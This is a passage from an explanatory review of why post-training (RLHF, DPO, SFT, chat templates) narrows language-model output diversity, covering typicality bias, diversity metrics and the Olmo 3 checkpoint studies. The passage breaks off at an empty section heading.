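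Their equation supports a weaker conclusion. If only A and B remain, both have an advantage of zero and their odds stop changing, so a tie alone doesn't cause collapse. As wrong answers become rarer, the advantages of the right ones shrink and A's lead grows more and more slowly. The claim that the odds between answers diverge exponentially is also too strong. With only two answers, the log-odds change at a rate equal to twice the product of their probabilities times the reward gap. This product approaches zero as one answer takes over, so the odds eventually grow in proportion to training time, much more slowly than exponentially.

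The equation also leaves out the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues write that it holds regardless of KL regularization, provided the objective is average reward. But adding a penalty changes the objective. They also say that the penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. Their argument therefore applies most directly to training without a penalty, such as the RLVR stage of Olmo 3. With a small β, the same feedback could still dominate for much of training, which would fit the collapse onto 1 or 2.

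Sinha and colleagues also trained agents on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others in the same batch, settled mainly on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The bonus makes an even split the best solution, so this is evidence that training can collapse even when its optimum is diverse. FlowRL, a comparison method designed to match a whole distribution instead of maximizing average reward, also settled on one region. The average-reward objective is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of collapse in that test.

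The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* contrasts standard training with a variant that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement, so its updates stop once the model's predictions of future reward are consistent.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

The arguments so far take the rewards as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the rewards themselves favor common answers, because raters prefer familiar and predictable text even when it is no better. They call this preference typicality bias.

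The idea comes from cognitive psychology. The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like things they have encountered often. The availability heuristic makes content that comes to mind easily seem more likely. Research on processing fluency finds that people judge easily processed material to be truer and better, and schema congruity theory predicts that they accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already believe. The studies Zhang and colleagues cite predate chatbots, so they make the bias plausible but don't show that it affects ratings of model answers.

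Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probabilities as a measure of familiarity, because pretraining teaches the model which text is common. They then write the reward as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base-model probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum, with the base model as the reference, gives

new probability ∝ (base-model probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

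The KL penalty and the raters' bias each contribute a power of the base-model probability, and the two exponents add up to γ. If several answers are equally useful, only their base-model probabilities distinguish them. An exponent above 1 then acts like a temperature below 1, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. A weaker KL penalty makes the effect stronger, since α is divided by β.

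Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer with the higher base-model probability was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each additional standard deviation of typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated the more helpful one by 1.42 to 1.47. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

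With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7. If a base model splits its probability 60–40 between two equally useful answers, the optimally trained model splits it about 94–6.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect on real answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 100 times smaller, γ is about 1.06, and the 60–40 split becomes 61–39. Two long answers with a 60–40 split have nearly the same typicality per token, so a bias toward per-token typicality barely favors one over the other.

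The bias can still matter when answers differ clearly in style. An answer one standard deviation more typical than another had at least 1.42 times the odds of a higher rating. With β at 0.1, the optimum raises that factor to the tenth power, which multiplies the base model's odds of giving the more typical answer rather than the other by about 33. A modest preference for conventional text could therefore make unconventional text rare, even if it barely affects the choice between two conventional answers.

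The HelpSteer result may not measure a bias. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and organization, all of which affect helpfulness. If a base model also assigns higher probability to clear writing, α partly measures quality that raters should reward. Length could also confound the result, because the analysis adjusts only for correctness.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, without matching the answer pairs for correctness. The preferred answer had the higher base-model probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The weakest results came from human comparisons of Reddit summaries, where the lowest figure is within sampling error of 50%. In another dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgments and the share was 57.5% to 60.2%. Human psychology can't directly explain GPT-4's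 preferences, although GPT-4 may have learned them from people.

Zhang and colleagues claim that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. Supporting that claim requires testing whether a model trained on ratings without this bias would keep its diversity, but the experiments only test whether raters favor typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites the bias as a reason that preference training reduces diversity, but this citation is not independent evidence.

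Typicality bias also can't account for every case of collapse. Raising probabilities to an exponent above 1 never changes the order of equally useful answers, so it can't explain why text-davinci-002 ranked random numbers so differently from the base models.

### From the optimum to real training

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out that practical algorithms only approximate the objective used to derive the formulas for the optimum. Developers also stop training early, partly to avoid over-optimization.

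In a second experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training a real language model narrowed its output somewhat, but nowhere near the 58-to-1 odds in the worked example. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and two standard algorithms, then tested it on creative questions. The average training reward rose from 10.9 to between 14.8 and 15.6. A measure of variety in meaning fell by about 13%, from 0.220 to 0.193 or 0.192, while variety of wording increased. The average number of distinct kinds of answer per question fell from 4.01 to 3.96 or 3.88, a difference within the margin of error.

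The optimum shows which way an objective pushes a model, but the size of the effect has to be measured. The proportions in the examples above depend heavily on β and on the scale of the rewards. A reward model that compresses its scores shrinks every gap between them, and halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β.

SFT needs a different explanation, because it has no reward to maximize and, if it works perfectly, only reproduces the mix of answers in its examples. The exception is SFT on answers already selected for high scores. GX-Chen and colleagues say this selection approximates the concentrated distribution that reinforcement learning aims for, and the model then learns to imitate it. OpenAI's FeedME method, which trained text-davinci-002 partly on top-rated answers, is an example. When SFT narrows a model's outputs without such selection, the cause must be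 something else. Zhang and colleagues mention two candidates from earlier research: the rigid templates that mark the turns in a chat, and overfitting to the examples.

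## How output diversity is measured

Most measures of output diversity start with a set of answers to one prompt, often 10 to 32 of them. Researchers score how much the answers differ and average the scores over many prompts. The result depends on what counts as a difference: a new token, a new phrase, a new meaning, or an answer that a user would find worth reading in addition to the others.

### Tokens and phrases

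Token entropy is the diversity measure that takes the least compute, because developers can calculate it from the model's probabilities without comparing answers. They usually average the entropy of the next-token distribution over the model's own output. This average is a poor guide to how many different ideas the model produces. Suppose one model writes 100-token stories, choosing between two completely different plots with equal probability at the first token and making no other choices. Its average entropy is 0.01 bits per token. A second model writes stories of the same length and always uses the same plot, but makes ten 50/50 choices between synonyms. Its average entropy is 0.1 bits per token, ten times as high, even though it has only one plot.

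Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of such sequences. The answers "It was a fire" and "It was a minor fire" contain nine words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.56. They contain seven two-word sequences, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.71. Distinct-n detects stock phrases well, but it counts a paraphrase as new.

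Distinct-n also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by comparing the count with what random draws would produce:

EAD = U ÷ (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

Here U is the number of different sequences, T is the total number of sequences and V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 random draws contain about 95 different words and 1,000 draws contain about 632. Distinct-1 falls from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the words come from the same source, while EAD is 1 in both cases.

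The correction can be much weaker in practice. Karouzos and colleagues set V to the size of the model's token vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 random draws contain about 9,500 different tokens, so the correction is only about 5%. Real text repeats tokens far more than random draws do, so long answers can still get a lower EAD.

Both measures pool all the answers, so a phrase repeated within one answer lowers the score just as a phrase shared between answers does. A base model that keeps repeating the same phrases within an answer can therefore score lower than an assistant that tells the same story in different words each time.

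### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers convert each answer into an embedding and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for identical embeddings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average similarity. Paraphrases usually have similar embeddings, so rewording an answer adds little to the distance. However, the result depends on the embedding model, and two texts on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if they reach opposite conclusions.

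The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of answers. Researchers put the similarities in a square table, divide every entry by the number of answers and compute the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the set's variation lies in each independent direction. The eigenvalues (λ) add up to one, so the entropy formula applies to them as if they were probabilities:

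Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 have a Vendi score of about 1.22, which means they count as about 1.22 answers. The similarity gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, whose entropy is 0.199 in natural logarithms, and e^0.199 is 1.22. An identical pair would count as one answer and an unrelated pair as two. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a Vendi score computed from embeddings does not independently confirm the mean distance, since both use the same similarities.

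Measuring contradictions between answers requires a different tool, a natural-language-inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The NLI score is one minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts) over all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated and above 1 when they mostly conflict. The score is useful for questions of opinion, where two answers can share a topic and vocabulary but take opposite sides.

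A high NLI score can be a sign of unreliability, because a model that gives several different wrong answers to an arithmetic problem also contradicts itself. NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues matched sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one answer with the first of another. Under this method, two essays that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated.

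### Answers that a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. The benchmark contains 1,100 prompts that should have many acceptable answers, such as "Tell me a riddle".

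The researchers labeled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. They use it to sort ten of a model's answers into groups. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the model's distinct score.

A second score, utility, also accounts for quality. A reward model rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one counts for nothing. Later answers count for less because utility is based on an assumed 80% chance that a user asks for another answer after each one. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.2, compared with 10 for a model that gave ten different perfect answers.

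Classifier errors can inflate the distinct score. Suppose a model gives ten versions of one answer, and the classifier wrongly separates a matching pair one time in five. If the errors are independent, the program will find about two groups on average instead of one. Small differences between low-scoring models therefore mean little.

### Agreement with human judgment

Tevet and Berant tested whether automatic measures could detect variety in content. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as they could. They then rewrote one of those responses five times without changing its content. A good measure should give the first set a higher score. The table shows how often each measure, with the best possible cutoff, correctly identified which type of set it was scoring. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

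| Measure | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Ratings by other crowd workers | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings did clearly better than word counts but worse than human ratings on all three tasks, though only slightly worse on the Reddit replies. The order reversed when Tevet and Berant tested how well each measure tracked the temperature setting. Distinct-n had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 with temperature, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings, so a researcher who tested it only against temperature would conclude that it works very well.

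In pilot tests, human raters gave low diversity scores to sets of answers that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge the quality of one answer first and then to ignore quality when scoring diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten answers.

These results come from short answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* also warns that developers typically trained and tested embedding models on text by people, which may differ from what language models write. NoveltyBench is a newer check that uses answers from language models. Its classifier matched human labels on 79 of 100 pairs not used in training. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also tried BERTScore, a similarity measure based on a language model's internal representations, and two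 older measures of word overlap. All three diverged from human judgment.

### Distance from a target

None of these measures shows how varied a model's answers should be. If researchers have a target, such as a fair die or a survey of the public, they can compare the model with it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the collision ratio, which is the chance that two of the model's answers match divided by the chance that two answers from the target match.

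Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the target gives each a third. Two answers sampled independently from the model match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. For the target, the probability is 1/3, so the ratio of the model's probability to the target's is 1.98. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For longer texts, researchers can replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

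The collision ratio compares the amount of spread but doesn't measure which answers are common. If the target probabilities for three answers were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the model's were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the ratio would be 1 even though the model favored the wrong answer. The KL divergence from target to model would be 1.46, whereas a perfect match would give 0. The paper proves that the probability of two sampled answers matching can't differ between the target and the model by more than the square root of this divergence, so a model close enough to the target must also have about the right amount of variety.

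### Repeated attempts at one problem

Problems with a checkable answer allow indirect measures, such as pass@k. With n attempts on record, of which c are correct, the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@8 is 77%.

The gain from extra attempts depends on how a model's successes are distributed across problems. Suppose two models each have an average accuracy of 50%. One always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is 50%. The other has an even chance on every problem, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. This gain doesn't prove that the second model uses more varied methods, because it could use the same method every time and make random arithmetic errors.

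Majority-vote gain is the improvement in accuracy from taking the most common of several answers instead of a single one. It is zero if the answers are all the same, and it can be negative. On a question with two possible answers, taking the majority of 15 independent attempts raises 60% accuracy to 79% but lowers 40% accuracy to 21%. A model that is right 95% of the time has little to gain however varied its solutions are, so comparisons are most informative between models with similar single-attempt accuracy.

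### Counting only good answers

Random text can be highly diverse but useless, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures "effective semantic diversity", the diversity of answers that are good enough to use. One experiment used 108 programming prompts that described the input but left the task open. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt, and the researchers ran them all on the same test inputs. A program was valid if it returned a result for every input without an error. Two valid programs counted as the same if their results matched on every input, even if their code differed.

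Preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than base or SFT models did. Among valid programs alone, however, they produced more duplicates than SFT models did. Both can be true because preference tuning also made more of the programs valid. For example, 8 valid programs that all behave differently score 8 out of 32, while 24 valid programs with 12 different behaviors score 12 out of 32.

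The paper's second test used 100 story prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales between 0 and 1. The score for a pair was the product of the two stories' quality ratings and (1 − similarity). The table shows results, multiplied by 100, for Llama-3.1-8B and four models made from it, three of them with the open Tulu recipes.

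| Model | Quality | EAD | Dissimilarity | Quality-weighted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 32.2 | 96.4 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 58.6 | 98.5 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 88.8 | 98.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3.1 after reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 98.9 | 24.2 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.3 | 98.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Tulu 3.1 is the most varied of the five by EAD and the least varied by dissimilarity. It scores well above the base model but below the SFT model on quality-weighted diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar conflict in Olmo 3's stories, where EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

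Tulu 3.1's lead over the base model depends on counting quality twice in the formula. Multiplying average dissimilarity by average quality only once would give both models a score of about 22. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored below the base model even with quality counted twice.

The paper also reports that preference-tuned models beat SFT models on stories, but its raw scores give little support for this. Tulu models trained with reinforcement learning had higher quality-weighted diversity than the matching SFT models in only four of nine comparisons. The evidence that preference tuning beats SFT is therefore much stronger for programs than for stories.

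The choice of judge, human or automated, also affects the result. A judge that prefers conventional writing, as human raters may, would give unusual stories lower quality scores and make a model with little variety in its output look better.

### What else can change a score

**Temperature.** Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for Olmo 3's base model is 1.0. Lowering the temperature and changing a related sampling cutoff reduced the base model's mean embedding distance by 11% and its EAD by 18%. NoveltyBench uses a temperature of 1, so its scores aren't directly comparable with results sampled at lower temperatures.

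Some measures of diversity change with the number of samples. A model with four equally likely answers gives an average of about 2.7 distinct answers in 4 attempts and nearly always gives all four in 32. The share of distinct answers falls from 68% to about 12%, while the chance that two random answers differ stays at 75%. The Vendi score rises with sample size. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.9, ten answers score 1.65 and a hundred score 2.18. Sample size is a particular problem after quality filtering, which leaves each model with a different number of answers.

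Answer length affects word counts and can also affect embeddings, since many embedding models ignore text beyond a fixed limit. Karouzos and colleagues found that average answer length did not predict diversity across their 15 tasks. But they averaged over models, so their result can't rule out an effect of length when one model writes longer answers than another to the same prompt.

Refusals and wrong answers can inflate diversity scores. If a model refuses in the same words half the time and otherwise gives one fixed answer, about half of all pairs of its outputs differ, even though it has only one answer. Varied mistakes also raise the score. Removing refusals and mistakes solves this problem but can make comparisons between models uneven. Karouzos and colleagues measure diversity among correct answers, which requires at least two per prompt, so a weak model's score may come mainly from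 easy prompts, while a strong model's score also includes harder ones.

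## Comparing models before and after each stage of training

Some developers publish a checkpoint from every stage of post-training, so researchers can give each one the same prompts and see when the answers become more alike. This is the most direct evidence of which stage reduces diversity. But successive stages usually differ in their data as well as their method, so a drop in diversity after DPO is not necessarily due to DPO itself.

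### Early comparisons

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling on summarization and instruction following. Best-of-N draws several answers from a model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the best, so it selects for reward without further training. On summarization, RLHF reduced both per-input and across-input diversity, by several measures of wording and meaning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity on instruction following. Later papers often cite only the summarization result. The instruction-following result doesn't rule out a loss of diversity relative to the base model, because the fine-tuned models could all have lost similar amounts.

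*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a controlled training pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, while Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, cite it as evidence that SFT alone can reduce diversity. Both readings could be right if the two steps reduce different kinds of diversity.

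Karouzos and colleagues list further disagreements. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO when models wrote narratives. Dang and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning problems improved single-attempt results but lowered pass@k. West and Potts found that base models did better than aligned ones on tasks that call for randomness or creativity, but their comparison doesn't show which training stage caused the difference. These studies used different models, data and tasks, any of which could explain the disagreement.

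### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues reduced this problem by following several training routes from the same base model. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages of the Think branch, three stages of the Instruct branch, and six RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For each prompt they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts each, included summaries, programs, math problems, stories and conversations about contested values. They deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the results describe only final answers.

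The table shows the average change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models lost diversity at different stages but ended at nearly the same level. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so 16 answers from either finished model counted, on average, as fewer than two distinct answers.

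Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing mainly to the SFT data. The answers used to train Think came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, with the reasoning traces removed. A model that imitates two teachers well will be about as narrow as the two combined, which would explain Think's large drop in diversity at SFT.

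But Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and training on the broader data reduced that loss to 38%. The −38 in the table combines a large loss with a later partial recovery. The broader data apparently restored some diversity, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the base model would have lost if it had been trained directly on the same data. Instruct's SFT checkpoint was less varied than Think's on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable requirements, and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Karouzos and colleagues' statement that Think lost more on all 15 tasks is therefore wrong for those two.

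DPO's effect on diversity looks small in Think partly because less diversity remained after SFT. DPO removed about 10% of the remaining diversity in Think and 37% in Instruct, so the lower starting point doesn't explain the whole gap. Karouzos and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are too, which leaves DPO little contrast to learn from. The two branches also used different preference pairs, and Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and GPT-judged comparisons that Think's lacked.

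The effect of each stage varies widely between tasks, so the averages are only a rough guide to what will happen on a particular task. DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity when Instruct had to predict the output of a program. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DPO added 21%, but reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because most of these models had learned little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The clearest exception is a variant with extra training on code, which raised first-try success on the programming test HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its programs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's.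 But its correct programs had a mean embedding distance of only 0.071, lower than Instruct's 0.091, so much of the variety came from programs that didn't work.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of its diversity on average, while the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. Much of this gap comes from one task, predicting program outputs, where the instruction-following model's diversity doubled. Without that task, the gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 5.

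### More varied wording, less varied content

Variety of wording rose in both branches on 10 of the 15 tasks, even though variety of meaning fell on all of them. Wording also became less varied on the other five tasks, which were mostly math and code. On PRISM, the conversations about contested values, Think's EAD score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that post-training made the answers more diverse. Part of the rise in wording variety may come from the base model repeating itself within an answer.

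Diversity of meaning fell most where several answers are legitimate or tempting. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. In story writing, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both branches, yet the judge model rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Win rates alone would therefore give a developer no reason to change the training.

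### Removing the reasoning step

The Think models' answers might be similar because the models always reason in the same way before answering. To check, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They concluded that skipping the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, and that the narrowing is therefore in the models' weights.

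Their results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, mean embedding distance roughly doubled on all three summarization sets, and on summaries of Reddit posts it reached 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. On the Reddit posts, the judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it, below even the base model's 26%. Much of the extra variety may therefore come from bad summaries. On most of the other 12 tasks diversity barely changed, and on HumanEval it fell by half. The model also never skipped its reasoning in training, so the test is better evidence that skipping it is not an easy remedy than it is of what causes the loss of diversity.

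### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of good ones. They computed mean embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If the distance falls almost as much among correct answers as among all answers, most of the loss is reduced variety among correct answers. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The fourth column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers, and the last gives the share reported in the paper.

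| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | True narrowing, from these averages | True narrowing, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% across math tasks |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Post-training therefore mostly removed acceptable answers on IFEval and failing programs on HumanEval. The stated figure for MBPP is doubtful because the averages imply that removing errors accounts for 38% of the loss, so the paper may have swapped the two shares. The paper also compared programs by their grammatical parts. By this measure, the average distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, which also suggests substantial narrowing.

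The HumanEval result depends on very few problems. Even with 16 attempts, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23, and the calculation needs at least two correct answers per problem. Instruct solved 98%, so the comparison is between the base model's answers to a few problems, probably easy ones, and Instruct's answers to nearly all of them. This mismatch affects the other tasks less, because the base model solved more of those problems.

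Variety among correct answers is useful for majority voting. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on math were each right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the majority of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for Think.

### SFT can widen a model's answers too

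If two narrow teachers produce a narrow model, training on varied human answers should produce a varied one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this by comparing models with the people whose answers they learn from. It uses the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model repeats itself more than people do.

The paper splits the average ratio after training into three sources of error:

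average ratio = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) ÷ target's chance of a match

Variance is how much a model's probabilities would differ if training were repeated on a new sample of data. This random error alone makes each model's answers less varied than people's, even when the models are right on average. Suppose people split 50–50 between two answers, and small samples lead half of the trained models to a 70–30 split and half to 30–70. The average across models is still 50–50, but two answers from any one model match 58% of the time instead of 50%.

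Bias can also make a model too varied. If people split 80–20 between two answers, two of their answers match 68% of the time. Two answers from a model that starts at 50–50 and has barely learned anything match only 50% of the time. The alignment term is twice the sum, over all answers, of the target probability times the model's average error, or 2 × (0.8 × −0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) = −0.36. The squared bias adds back 0.18, which gives the gap of −0.18. The SFT objective doesn't determine whether the total is positive or negative.

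In the first experiment, the researchers trained 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest data sizes and too narrow over most of the range of sizes. Models that started with a preference for a few common tokens were too narrow, and at the smallest data size, next tokens sampled from them matched each other about 4.5 times as often as tokens sampled from the language itself.

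The second experiment used answers from three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families each received a demographic description and a question with lettered options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had a ratio close to 1. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 human answers, all four models were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. But a little fine-tuning could move the ratio away from 1, and at one point Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22.

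With all the data, the models also gave the right answers in roughly the right proportions, and the ratios stayed between 1.01 and 1.08 when the researchers compared the models' answers with those of people left out of training. Those people answered the same questions used in training, so the result shows only that a model can learn how opinion divides on questions it has trained on, which is easier than predicting the division on a new question.

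The paper's bound on the chance of a match explains why more data should eventually help. If C is that chance, then

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

The chance that two answers match depends on pairs of independent answers, and the KL divergence between pairs is twice that between single answers. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can differ given their KL divergence, then gives the bound. SFT minimizes this divergence, so the bound tightens as the fit improves. The bound was loose on the surveys, allowing typical gaps of about 0.11 to 0.21 when the measured gaps were 0.02 to 0.03.

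The bound is nearly useless for long answers because KL divergence adds up over tokens. In a 500-token answer, an average of 0.002 per token totals 1, and at that total the bound permits any difference. The third experiment, on programs, therefore relies on measurement alone. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models on accepted solutions to programming-contest problems and compared the structure of the code. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models were too narrow, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.64, and the two Qwen models were too varied, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84. Afterward, all four ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00.

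The Qwen figures are weak evidence because the measure skips any output that isn't valid Python, and only 13.5% of one Qwen model's outputs were valid before fine-tuning. The two Qwen models also ran with different default settings, and only one reasoned before answering. The surveys are stronger evidence, at least for one-letter answers.

None of these experiments includes preference training. A model that fits its SFT data perfectly can still lose diversity during preference training, because even the ideal result of that stage may be a narrow range of outputs. But the experiments show that imitation need not reduce diversity, and they make Think's two teachers a more plausible cause of Think's loss of diversity than SFT as a method.

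### The effect of the chat format

Assistants receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Yun and colleagues tested whether the template affects diversity when the weights stay the same. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests, both in the full template and as bare instructions, at a temperature of 1. The bare instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short everyday stories, the mean embedding distance, which is higher when the stories differ more, was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. In another test, a random news item was requested 1,024 times. The answers covered sports, health, politics and other subjects without the template, but were overwhelmingly about science with it.

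One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had gone through SFT but no preference training. Its answers were also less varied with the template in eight of nine tasks, so preference training isn't needed for the effect.

Yun and colleagues then found that replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or using only the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered some diversity, but less than removing the template completely. With the full template, the model's entropy was lower from early in the reply. They conclude that the model learns during SFT to treat a chat layout as a cue for a narrow range of replies. This fits Janus's earlier observation that text-davinci-002 chose random numbers more evenly in a Python session than in a chat.

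The scores count any difference between answers, including differences in quality. A model outside its usual format may go off topic or continue the instruction instead of following it, which also increases the distance between answers. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Yun and colleagues found that keeping the same format in training and use was crucial for math problems and for instructions with strict requirements, so dropping the template can hurt performance on these tasks.

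These results conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' claim that diversity loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone." They removed only the reasoning, which is one part of the format. The narrow behavior may well be in the weights, but how much of it appears depends on the prompt.

The chat format also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. *I've Seen How This Goes (2026)*, which compares four stages of the older model OLMo 2, gives the base model plain text and the later checkpoints their chat templates. People normally use each kind of model this way, but both the prompt format and the training change between the base model and SFT. Some of the drop in diversity at SFT could disappear if every checkpoint received the same plain prompt.

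### Which stage is responsible

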